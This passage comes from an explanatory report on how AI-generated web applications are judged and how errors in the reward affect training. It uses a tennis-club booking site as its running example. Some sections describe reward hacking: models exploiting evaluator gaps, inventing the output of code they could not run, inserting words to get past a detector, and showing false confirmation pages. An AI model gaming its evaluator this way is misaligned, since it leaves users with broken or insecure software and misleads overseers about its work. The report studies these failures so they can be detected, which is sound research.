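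Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. A commenter suggests a more familiar example: it is easy to multiply two large primes, but very hard to tell whether a given large number is the product of two primes.

Other commenters doubt that this matters much in practice. One compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that stops can send back one they can't understand, and the tennis club could send back a site whose booking code is too tangled to check. The prime-number example also becomes easy if whoever made the number supplies the two primes, just as a program is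 easier to check when it comes with a proof.

Another commenter attributes the difficulty to "adversarial inputs". A checker for one simple program is easy to write, but a checker for every program must also handle programs chosen to defeat it. A participant who defends the post accepts much of this but argues that asking for another attempt won't help much. If an adversary, even an implicit one, is looking for programs that fool the checker, the next attempt may fool the customer as well.

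One commenter observes that it is easy to write a harmless piece of HTML, the code that describes web pages, but hard to verify that a stranger's HTML is harmless. Most sites therefore don't accept raw HTML from users and instead offer a simple text editor, which limits submissions to what the site can easily check.

Checking a program's security may be harder than writing the program, because it can be extremely hard to establish that it has no security flaws. But someone who reports a flaw can demonstrate it by attacking the program. For example, an agent that claims to have found a leak in the club's application could prove it by producing a member's phone number. Anyone can check that one attack without considering all possible attacks. This makes AI reviewers useful even if nobody trusts their opinions. However, a reviewer's failure to find a leak doesn't prove that there is none, and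 fixing every reported flaw doesn't guarantee that none remain.

Experience with language models also leaves open whether checking is generally easier than producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews work in which separate checkers improve models' results in mathematics and code, but cites other tasks where models seem better at producing answers than at checking them.

### Why training resembles an adversary

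Training a coding model can have much the same effect as an adversary trying to fool the evaluator, even though nobody training the model wants that and the model needn't intend it. Training searches through many attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more common, whatever the reason for their scores.

A little of this selection usually helps. McCarthy's search needed an exact test, but *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that selecting results with an approximate judge still raises their expected quality. It doesn't guarantee a correct result. If a judge rates four sites for the club and picks the highest-rated one, its choice will probably be better than a random one.

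Selecting more strongly for high scores can favour sites that exploit the evaluator over good ones. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's early attempts are good sites, which score 0.8 on average because even good sites fail a few checks. Another 0.5 per cent are bad sites that exploit a gap in the evaluator and score 1. The good sites outnumber these exploits by 20 to 1, so a high score is good evidence of quality at first. Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by a factor proportional to its score. The ratio of exploits to good sites then grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, per round, and the exploits outnumber the good sites after 14 rounds (1.25¹⁴ ≈ 23). Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also favour whatever scores highest.

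The commenter's advice to send back a doubtful program doesn't solve this. In training, the evaluator sends back thousands of attempts, and the model learns from every rejection what the evaluator will accept.

A model in training resembles an adversary only in part, because a human attacker can study the evaluator and plan an exploit that nobody has tried, whereas training can reinforce an exploit only after some attempt has used it. A flaw the model never encounters does no harm. But a more capable model tries more things and may be able to work out what the evaluator checks. The Qwen team conclude in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed evaluator stays reliable as the model improves, so developers have to keep updating it. They can do that only if someone notices that the scores no longer match the quality of the sites.

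## How accurately people and machines judge web applications

Researchers usually check whether an evaluator's scores reflect the quality of websites by comparing the scores with people's judgments. But if two careful people often disagree about the same site, a machine that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. Any report of a machine's accuracy should therefore include how often people agree with each other.

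### How often people agree

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from a public collection of 10,501 requests for web pages. For each request, two models had each built a page, and the user who wrote the request had voted on the results. Two experts tried both pages for 100 of these requests and said which was better, or whether it was a tie. The experts gave the same answer for 65 per cent of the pairs.

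The researchers then wrote rubrics for 50 requests. Each rubric is a tree of yes-or-no questions about what the user intended, what the page shows and how it behaves. Two annotators using these rubrics agreed on 92 per cent of the pairs.

Much of that gain comes from ties. Excluding ties, agreement was 91.3 per cent without a rubric and 95.5 per cent with one. In the first test, the experts disagreed about 35 pairs. If the 91.3 per cent figure covers only the pairs where both experts picked a winner, they picked opposite winners in at most 8 pairs (8.7 per cent of no more than 100). The other disagreements, at least 27, were about whether either page was better.

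So the rubric may mostly have set a convention for how large a difference has to be before it counts. This makes the labels consistent but adds no information about the pages.

There is some evidence that rubrics also help people notice faults. The Qwen team report in *The Verification Horizon* that rubrics made their annotators less inclined to prefer pages that look impressive but don't work. The exact wording of the rubrics seems to matter little. A third annotator using model-written rubrics reached the same verdicts as those from the human-written rubrics on 90 per cent of the pairs. However, the model had been shown a few examples, so it may have picked up the same conventions.

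Experts can agree closely with each other without judging what the user wanted. If a rubric's only criterion were that the page is blue, they would agree almost perfectly. Without a rubric, the experts matched the original user's vote for only 53 per cent of the pairs, or 77.4 per cent ignoring ties. Li and colleagues suspect that the users' votes partly reflect personal bias. This is plausible, but the user also wrote the request and may have wanted something that the experts couldn't see in it. Li and colleagues made this comparison only for experts without a rubric, so we don't know whether the rubric brought the experts closer to the users or just closer to each other.

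### Written steps carried out by a browser agent

People agree more easily about narrow questions, such as whether clicking a particular button opens a particular page. Tran and colleagues built the evaluation for *Vibe Code Bench* out of such questions. It works like this:

1. A model drafts the description of an application and between 6 and 23 workflows for testing it. Two product managers edit them and check that the description states or clearly implies everything the workflows test.
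2. A coding model receives the description and has up to five hours to build the application. It has to use a prescribed set of programming tools, because applications built with freely chosen tools varied too much to test consistently.
3. The evaluation system starts the application. If the application doesn't start, all its workflows fail.
4. For each workflow, a browser agent opens a fresh browser session, carries out the written steps and marks each one as passed or failed. A workflow also fails if the agent runs out of time.
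5. A workflow passes if at least 90 per cent of its steps pass. The application's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass.

The 964 workflows contain 10,131 steps, or about ten and a half each. Under the 90 per cent rule, a ten-step workflow can pass with one failed step. This makes sense if the failure is a mislabelled heading, but the workflow also passes if a member logs in, picks a court, presses "Book" and sees a confirmation, and only the last step fails because the booking does not appear in the calendar. A nine-step workflow must pass every step, since eight out of nine is only 89 per cent.

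To check the browser agent's verdicts, Tran and colleagues had people do the same work on 18 applications that three models had built from six descriptions. Two of three reviewers went through each application by hand and marked its steps, 1,401 in all. Depending on the pair, reviewers agreed on 88.6 to 93.6 per cent of the steps they both marked.

The browser agent's accuracy depended heavily on the model controlling it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's standard judge, the agent agreed with the reviewers on 86.4 per cent of steps on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 86.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.7 per cent, but GPT-5.2 reached only 36.1 per cent. The benchmark appeared in March 2026, and newer models have since replaced these.

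Marking steps at random would produce about 50 per cent agreement with the reviewers, so GPT-5.2 must have made some systematic mistake. An agent that marked every step as failed, for example, would agree with the reviewers only on the steps that really failed. Yet GPT-5.2 came joint third of 16 models at building the applications. A model's skill at building is therefore a poor guide to its skill at judging, and anyone who adopts a new judge model has to check it first.

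Agreement on steps can also overstate accuracy on whole workflows. Suppose that all ten steps of a workflow really work, and that the agent wrongly fails each of them with an independent probability of 14 per cent. The workflow passes if the agent fails at most one step, which has probability

$$0.86^{10} + 10 \times 0.14 \times 0.86^{9} \approx 0.58$$

The agent would then fail a flawless workflow 42 per cent of the time. The real rate is probably lower, because the reviewers made some of the mistakes, and the agent made others by passing steps it should have failed. A developer who wants to reward workflows needs to know how often the agent misjudges a whole workflow, but the agreement study covers only steps.

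The agent's verdicts were fairly repeatable, although it could have repeated the same mistakes. When it tested the same 18 applications five times, the standard errors of the average scores were between 1 and 3 percentage points.

Other 2026 checks of automatic judges produced broadly similar figures. *Video2Code* (2026) tests whether a model can rebuild a web page from a video of someone using it, and *LongWebBench* (2026) tests whether a model can build long pages with many interactions. *TeleGen* (2026) gives a coding model information about how its application behaves while running. *WebUIProof* (2026) and *JoyFrontBench* (2026) are test sets for the parts of an application that users see.

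| Source | What the judge decided | Cases checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Video2Code* | Whether the page reproduces one action from the video | A sample of tasks | 96.0% |
| *TeleGen* | Whether a task on the site succeeded | 60 | 90.0% |
| *LongWebBench* | Whether one step of an interaction succeeded | 455 | 89.5% |
| *JoyFrontBench* | Whether the application meets one criterion | 726 | 83.5% |
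| *WebUIProof* | Whether a test succeeded fully, partly or not at all | 100 | About 80% or more |

The best result comes from a very narrow question. When the *Video2Code* judge also scored how closely a page resembled the original, its score was within 10 points of the human score in only 70.2 per cent of cases. In *WebUIProof*, some errors arose because the browser agent often ran out of steps before it finished a test. Agreement rose when the researchers raised its limit from 5 steps to 15.

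Browser-based judging seems to have improved since 2025. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model judges on recordings of agents doing tasks on existing websites, such as posting on a forum. For every judge, at least 30 per cent of the attempts it accepted had failed. In the *TeleGen* audit, a person disagreed with 2 of the 30 successes and 4 of the 30 failures that the judge reported. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

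Lù and colleagues also tested the hand-written rules that came with the tasks. These seldom counted a failed attempt as a success, but they counted 44 per cent of successful attempts as failures, because an agent can complete a task in a way that the rules don't cover. Two experts gave the same verdict on success for 89.3 per cent of attempts.

### Judges that read code and look at screenshots

A model can also judge an application without operating it. In the main version that Li and colleagues tested, the judge receives the request, the code of two pages, a screenshot of each, and a list of criteria covering functionality, appearance, code quality and interactivity. It scores each page from 1 to 5 on every criterion, and the page with the higher total wins.

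Li and colleagues compared these verdicts with labels from experts who had used rubrics. Across 654 pairs of pages, the experts preferred the first page in 269, preferred the second in 276 and called 109 ties. Always choosing the second page would therefore match the experts 42 per cent of the time. The best model, GPT-4.1, matched them 70.3 per cent of the time, and a human judge 84.6 per cent. Models from several companies levelled off near 70 per cent, with diminishing gains from larger models.

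GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts dropped to 60.9 per cent when it scored each page separately and the researchers compared the scores afterwards. This is a drawback for training, where a reward is usually a score for a single attempt. Replacing the five-point scales with the rubric's yes-or-no questions recovered much of the loss. Answering a definite question is apparently easier than deciding whether a page deserves a 3 or a 4 for interactivity.

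The judges relied mostly on the code. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 69.6 per cent of pairs when it saw only the code, and on 60.6 per cent when it saw only a screenshot. The order of the pages also affected the judges' verdicts, although they were instructed to ignore it. When Li and colleagues asked only which page was better and then swapped the pages, GPT-4.1 gave a different verdict in about 17 per cent of cases, usually because it favoured whichever page came second.

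Li and colleagues traced many of the errors to two weaknesses. One is failing to recognise that two features do the same job. In their example, a page needed a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", and the model had built one labelled "Presentation". The judges had instructions to accept equivalent features. A person accepted the row, but a model judge and a browser agent rejected it. In the tennis club's application, such a judge might reject a working "Reserve" button because the rubric uses the word "Book".

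The other weakness is in checking whether a feature actually works. Li and colleagues assembled 502 cases, each with a page, a task to try on it and the correct answer about whether the task is possible. They measured precision, the share of accepted cases that are really good, and recall, the share of good cases that the judge accepts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

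where $TP$ is the number of good cases the judge accepts, $FP$ the number of false positives and $FN$ the number of false negatives.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 75.1% |

The two judges were equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4.1 accepted code that looked relevant even when it didn't work. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate screens, sometimes failed to navigate a page and then reported that the task was impossible. Combining a code reader with a browser agent raised agreement by little more than one percentage point in the comparisons of whole pages.

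All these judge models date from 2025 or earlier. *UI2App* (2026) used a much newer one, GPT-6 Luna, to read the code and screenshots of generated applications and decide whether each interaction works, partly works or fails. In 81.8 per cent of 868 cases, its verdict matched that of people who had watched the applications run.

But a newer automatic judge doesn't always do this well. *OCTAVE* (2026), a test set for browser games, compared human and automatic verdicts on 241 requirements and found that they matched in 149 cases, or 62 per cent. One person played and judged each game, while the automatic judge based its verdicts on the source code. The people considered 183 of the requirements satisfied, and the automatic judge rejected 81 of those.

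People also need to use an application to judge it properly. For *WebCoder* (2026), professional annotators with web development experience compared 160 pairs of results from screenshots to check a model judge that had used the applications. The annotators and the model disagreed mostly about interactions, such as whether a filter narrows a list correctly, which nobody can confirm from a screenshot. In such cases the human label may be less reliable than the model's.

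### Judges that use the application

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing an application in use helps a judge. A browser agent performs up to 30 actions, such as clicks, drags and key presses, while the system records the screen. The judge then examines the request, the code and the recording. The agent can choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, plan all its actions at the start, or click on visible controls at random. Choosing one action at a time gave the best results, but even random clicking often helped.

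Chi and colleagues tested how well models could predict which of two websites a user would prefer, using 6,858 pairs from July 2026. In each pair, a user had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites before voting for one. The researchers removed ties and sites that failed to build. Given only the code, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the user's choice 65.6 per cent of the time. A screenshot of the opening page raised this to 67.6 per cent, and a recording to 69.1 per cent. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, recordings made no measurable difference. A smaller model that the researchers trained on 20,160 earlier votes did slightly better than either of the other two models, at just over 70 per cent.

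These figures come from a quite different test from *WebDevJudge*, although they are similar to GPT-4.1's 70.3 per cent there. The newer test has no ties, so guessing gives 50 per cent, and the judge must predict one user's preference instead of the verdict of experts who shared a rubric. In *WebDevJudge*, the experts matched users' votes 77.4 per cent of the time when ties were ignored. If people would do about as well on the newer pairs, a judge at 69 or 70 per cent is not far behind them, and much of the remaining error comes from differences in taste that no judge could predict.

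Chi and colleagues also tested whether a judge can tell if an application meets a stated requirement. They collected conversations in which users had asked an agent to make a game, and turned the users' complaints into requirements. For example, if a player fell through the platforms, the requirement was that the player can stand on them. People then checked the labels for whether each requirement was met. The final set had 412 requirements for 222 versions of games, and the games met 89 of the requirements and failed 323.

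| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Broken requirements | Working requirements | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code only | 63.0% | 91.0% | 77.0% |
| Also playing the game | 71.1% | 92.1% | 81.6% |

The headline score, which rose from 77.0 to 81.6 per cent, weights broken and working requirements equally. Because more than three quarters of the 412 requirements were broken, the share of all requirements that the judge labelled correctly is lower, about 69 per cent from the code and 76 per cent after playing.

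Nearly all of the gain came from broken requirements, which suggests that using an application mainly helps a judge notice faults. But the judge still missed 29 per cent of the faults, even though it had each requirement in writing and a player had found each fault just by playing. When the judge had to work out which requirements were broken, the task was hard with or without playing. That is closer to the tennis club's situation, because nobody would tell the judge that strangers can read the members' phone numbers.

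### Where screenshots are not enough

A judge that operates an application through a browser still judges it by what appears on the screen. Nukrai and colleagues examined this limitation when they checked the browser agent for *EvoWeb*, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They picked 300 test runs at random, with equal numbers for new features, older features and combinations of the two. Without seeing the agent's scores, research engineers scored each run as a fail, a partial pass or a pass. The engineers worked from the agent's screenshots and recorded actions, and opened the application only when these weren't enough to decide.

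The engineers and the agent gave the same score in 87.7 per cent of the runs. Most tests passed, which makes agreement easier. The engineers gave a full pass to 212 runs, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 70.7 per cent of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.877 - 0.566}{1 - 0.566} \approx 0.72$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the agent had given the same numbers of passes, partial passes and fails at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.72 is good but well short of perfect. Of the 62 runs that the engineers failed, the agent gave 7 a full pass and 7 a partial pass.

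Of the 37 disagreements between the engineers and the agent, 24 came from the 39 runs where the engineers had to open the application. They agreed with the agent in only 15 of those runs (38.5 per cent), compared with 95.0 per cent of the 261 runs where screenshots were enough. The engineers found navigation mistakes by the agent only in those 39 runs.

The engineers opened the application only in unclear cases, so the 38.5 per cent does not estimate how often browser agents are right in general. The 95 per cent is also limited, because someone looking at the agent's screenshots can check only whether the agent read them correctly. If the application showed a false confirmation page, the agent and the engineer might both accept it, and the result would count as agreement.

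### Ranking models and scoring single attempts

Despite these errors, automatic judges often rank models in nearly the same order as people do. The Qwen team tested a judge that reads the code, looks at screenshots, and scores each item on a checklist from 0 to 10. Eight models had each built a page for all 671 tasks, and each task had about 26 checklist items. The team ran the judge on two of their own models from the first half of 2026.

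They compared the judge's ranking of the eight models with a human ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.81 with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and 0.905 with Qwen3.6-Max. They also calculated Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret. Eight models form 28 pairs, and if the judge and the people order $D$ of these pairs differently, then

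$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2D}{28}$$

The values were 0.714 and 0.786, which correspond to four reversed pairs for Qwen3.7-Plus and three for Qwen3.6-Max.

The judge did much worse on single comparisons between two models' pages for the same task. Qwen3.7-Plus agreed with people on 40 to 41 per cent of these comparisons. Qwen3.6-Max agreed with them on only 34 to 36 per cent, although it produced the better ranking.

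These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. If every comparison had a winner, guessing would give 50 per cent, and a judge that did worse than that would be very unlikely to rank the models so well. The figures make more sense if a tie was a third possible verdict. Suppose people called 40 per cent of the comparisons ties and the judge called none. A judge that was right about 68 per cent of the rest would then agree with people only 41 per cent of the time overall (0.6 × 0.68 ≈ 0.41). The Qwen team don't break down the figures by ties. They counted 15,698 comparisons, although 671 tasks with 28 pairs each would give 18,788, so they left out about a sixth for some reason. Agreement of 34 to 41 per cent is therefore weak evidence that this judge is worse than the others.

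The same contrast appears in results that don't depend on ties. The *OCTAVE* judge agreed with people on only 62 per cent of individual requirements, but its ranking of eight systems had a correlation of 0.95 with theirs. The *UI2App* judge was wrong about nearly a fifth of the interactions but put six models in the right order. When Nukrai and colleagues replaced their judge with models from three other companies, the average Grade of the coding agents fell from 0.579 to as low as 0.457, yet at most 3 of the 28 pairs of agents changed places.

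Averaging explains most of this. Suppose that one model's sites are worth 60 points out of 100 on average and another's 57, and that the judge's score for any site is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. Over the same 671 tasks, the random error in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{15\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{671}} \approx 0.8$$

points. The true difference of 3 points is more than three and a half times as large, so the judge would put the two models in the right order more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But for a single pair of sites that differ by 3 points, the random error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 21 points. The judge would pick the better site only about 56 per cent of the time.

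Ranking is also easier when the models are far apart, and models of similar strength are harder to separate even after averaging. In the human scores for *UI2App*, the best model averaged 36 points and the worst 3. When the Qwen team's interactive judge scored the same recordings five times on a set of 300 tasks, the ratings of two models varied over ranges of 22 and 26 points, and the gap between the models was about 40.

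A training algorithm such as GRPO compares several attempts by one model at the same task, and these attempts tend to be more alike than the work of different models. Suppose the true quality of sites by different models has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 15. Real differences in quality then make up 20² / (20² + 15²), or 64 per cent, of the variance in the scores. If eight attempts by one model vary by only 5 points, that share falls to 5² / (5² + 15²), or 10 per cent, and most of the variation in reward would come from the judge's random error.

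Such a judge can still be useful for training, which also averages over very many attempts. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that consistently favour one kind of site don't. For example, a judge that slightly favours long code may still rank models correctly if they all write code of similar length, but a model in training could raise its score by writing more.

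## How errors, omissions and cost in a reward affect learning

An evaluator might accept 90% of good sites and reject 90% of bad ones. Whether that is reliable enough for training depends on what share of the model's sites are good to begin with, and on whether the model can change the evaluator's error rate.

### Expected reward under a faulty evaluator

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's attempts are really good. The evaluator accepts good attempts at a rate $t$ and bad ones at a rate $f$, and every accepted attempt gets a reward of 1. The expected reward is

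$$R = tp + f(1-p)$$

Training adjusts the model in the direction that raises $R$ fastest. This direction is the gradient, $\nabla R$, and the product rule of calculus splits it into three terms:

$$\nabla R = (t-f)\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla t + (1-p)\,\nabla f$$

The model can therefore get more reward by building good sites more often, by making its good sites easier for the evaluator to recognise, or by making its bad sites more likely to fool the evaluator.

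The rates $t$ and $f$ depend on the model as well as the evaluator, because they are averages over whatever the model currently produces. Early in training, most bad sites might crash, and any judge would reject them. Later, the bad sites might show a "Booking confirmed" page without storing the booking, and $f$ would rise even if the evaluator stayed the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, reports a case in which a model judge rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger one's.

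If the model can't influence $t$ or $f$, the last two terms are zero. The errors then shrink the gradient without changing its direction, as long as $t$ is greater than $f$. If the model can influence them, training may go somewhere else. Take a model that builds a good site 2 per cent of the time, and an evaluator with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$:

| Change | Expected reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | |
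| Good sites rise from 2% to 12% of attempts | 0.196 | 0.080 |
| The evaluator accepts 20% of bad sites instead of 10% | 0.214 | 0.098 |
| The evaluator accepts all good sites instead of 90% | 0.118 | 0.002 |

Becoming six times as likely to build a good site increases the model's reward less than doubling the rate at which its bad sites pass. This is because 98 per cent of its sites are bad, so a change in how the evaluator treats them affects nearly every attempt. With these error rates, a given increase in $p$ raises the reward more than the same increase in $f$ only when over 20 per cent of attempts are good.

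The table doesn't show which change is easier to learn. A trick that fools the judge may be much simpler than building a working booking system, or the model may never come across the trick.

### Accepted attempts as training data

Developers also use evaluators to select examples. They generate many attempts, keep the accepted ones and train the model to imitate them. In the example above, the share of accepted attempts that are good is

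$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 16\%$$

So about five out of six examples would be bad sites. If a stronger model made the attempts and half of them were good, 90 per cent of the sites accepted by the same evaluator would be good.

Generating more attempts doesn't help, because the first site the evaluator accepts still has only a 16 per cent chance of being good. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on code that also concluded that false positives limit how well this method can work, however much computing is used.

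Even so, 16 per cent is nearly eight times the original 2 per cent, so an imperfect filter can be worth using. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team reports that training on examples of long coding tasks worked better when an automated agent selected them than when the same amount of data was chosen at random.

### Errors that the model cannot influence

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how fast a model learns if an evaluator's error rates stay fixed. They use the full version of GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For a single task, the share of good attempts changes at the rate

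$$\dot p = \eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $t$ is greater than $f$, the model improves until all its attempts are good. If the two are equal, it learns nothing, and if $f$ is greater, it gets steadily worse.

How much learning slows depends on the share of attempts that are good. With $p = 0.02$, a perfect evaluator gives a standard deviation of 0.14, and the faulty one in the example gives 0.32 because false positives add variation. Learning then runs at 35 per cent of its speed with a perfect evaluator. When half of the attempts are good, it runs at 80 per cent. When 98 per cent are good, it falls to 35 per cent again, this time because of false negatives.

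Rad and colleagues tested the theory by randomly flipping some of the rewards for a small model that wrote Python programs. As they had predicted, accuracy rose when $t > f$ and fell when $t < f$. But the training runs were too short for the noisy versions to catch up. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With $t - f = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. False positives may have done more damage because, under the formula, they raise $\sigma$ more when good attempts are rare.

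Other experiments found that models can tolerate a lot of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 basic Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts. With up to 20 per cent of groups inverted, the model's final score stayed within about one percentage point of the score it reached when trained with correct results, although the uncertainty allows a loss of more than four points.

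Inverting every result in a group reverses the sign of every comparison in it. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average comparison is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so an error rate of 20 per cent leaves 60 per cent of the signal. Inverting the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10 per cent, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for inverting whole groups and 0.900 with no errors.

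Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with model judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The trained model scored 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Still, the weak judge lowered the score much more than 20 per cent random noise did, so the paper's title is true only of some imperfect verifiers.

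Gupta and Joshi describe a well-known experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. The Qwen result doesn't fit the theory, under which a model should learn nothing from completely random rewards because $t$ equals $f$. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test, because it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60 per cent of their text. This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

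### Errors that the model can learn to cause

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave an evaluator faults that a model could discover. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, a task whose answers a program can check exactly, but they made the evaluator also accept any answer that contained a particular word.

With the exact evaluator, the model learned to get 85.6 per cent of the sums right. It got 64.3 per cent right when the evaluator also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and 0.6 per cent when the accepted word was "python". When "Certainly" was accepted, the model began its answers with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. When "python" was accepted, it wrote Python code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

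The effect of rewarding a phrase depended on the quality of the answers that contained it, which Egashira and colleagues measured before the model learned to exploit the phrase. Performance collapsed when they rewarded a common phrase that appeared in worse-than-average answers. When the phrase appeared in better-than-average answers, performance usually plateaued, because the model got full reward whether or not it solved the problem, and improving further would not have increased its reward. Rare phrases that appeared in worse-than-average answers tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

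An evaluator's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm learning. In another experiment, the evaluator accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth update it was accepting nearly every answer, so $t - f$ was close to zero and learning stalled. When the researchers halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer, the evaluator made fewer mistakes at first but the models ended up worse.

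False negatives did less harm, even when they were very common. One evaluator rejected every correct answer written in English, and at the start almost all correct answers were in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, got past the language detector by inserting repeated English words. This corresponds to the term $p\,\nabla t$, which rewards the model for changing the style of its good answers. For the tennis club, a model might similarly learn to write "Book" on every button because the judge doesn't recognise "Reserve".

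Using an exact evaluator for one update in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it for half of the updates. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and also did the arithmetic. A web application has no exact evaluator, so a laboratory would have to use its most careful reviewers, and having them review half of the updates would be expensive.

Natural errors in a reward are sometimes harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of basic Python problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The number of false positives did not grow during 800 updates.

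Gupta and Joshi also report a study in which training with judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Many judges of web applications agree with people 70 to 90 per cent of the time. That range would be worrying if the study's figures applied to web applications, but they may not, because some disagreement about websites is a matter of taste and the survey's evidence comes mostly from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of evaluator errors in long tasks where an agent uses tools.

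### Goodhart's law and the missing security score

A reward that leaves something out produces false positives that a model can learn to cause. If nobody measures security, the evaluator accepts an insecure site every time. The general warning is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) traces the law to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose the tennis club notices that good booking sites tend to keep the courts booked, and decides to pay the developer according to the share of hours booked. The developer can then hide the cancel button, and the courts will be fully booked but often empty.

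Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb that doesn't predict how bad the outcome will be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more precise version. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

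If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Here is a version for the club's site with two attributes. Let the site's value to the club be the sum of its features and its security, and suppose that limited effort requires

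$$\text{features}^2 + \text{security}^2 \le 100$$

The evaluator measures only features, and training starts from a fairly secure site:

| Features (measured) | Security (not measured) | Value to the club |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The value rises slightly at first, because the site starts with too few features, and then falls while the measured score keeps rising. Someone who checked the site only early on would conclude that the proxy worked.

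In this example the damage is limited because security can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's overall satisfaction below any given level. First, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to make things very bad before it reaches its minimum. Second, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, so that no amount of extra features can make up for the loss.

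Real training doesn't meet all these assumptions. It usually stops long before the model finds the highest possible score. Security also doesn't always compete with features. Using a safe routine for reading uploaded files takes no more effort than using a dangerous one, and a working login system is useful for both security and features. In such cases the reward neither encourages nor discourages insecure code.

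The theorem is most relevant where weakening a protection makes something else work, as in the 100 insecure repairs that Deng and colleagues found. An evaluator that leaves out security rewards each of these repairs. Leaving out security also widens the gap between the two invented sites compared earlier. Leaky Site A led secure Site B by 83.25 to 78.5 when security had a 10 per cent weight, and it leads by 90.3 to 77.2 when security is dropped and the other weights are scaled up.

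Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits, which guarantees that a higher score is a real improvement. This is hard to do for attributes nobody has listed, though a laboratory could at least reject any site that fails a standard set of security tests. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. In their model, this works if the robot changes things slowly enough for the person to react and lowers omitted attributes only when doing so raises the measured ones.

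### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Perhaps a carefully simplified reward could leave out details without ever encouraging anything bad. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

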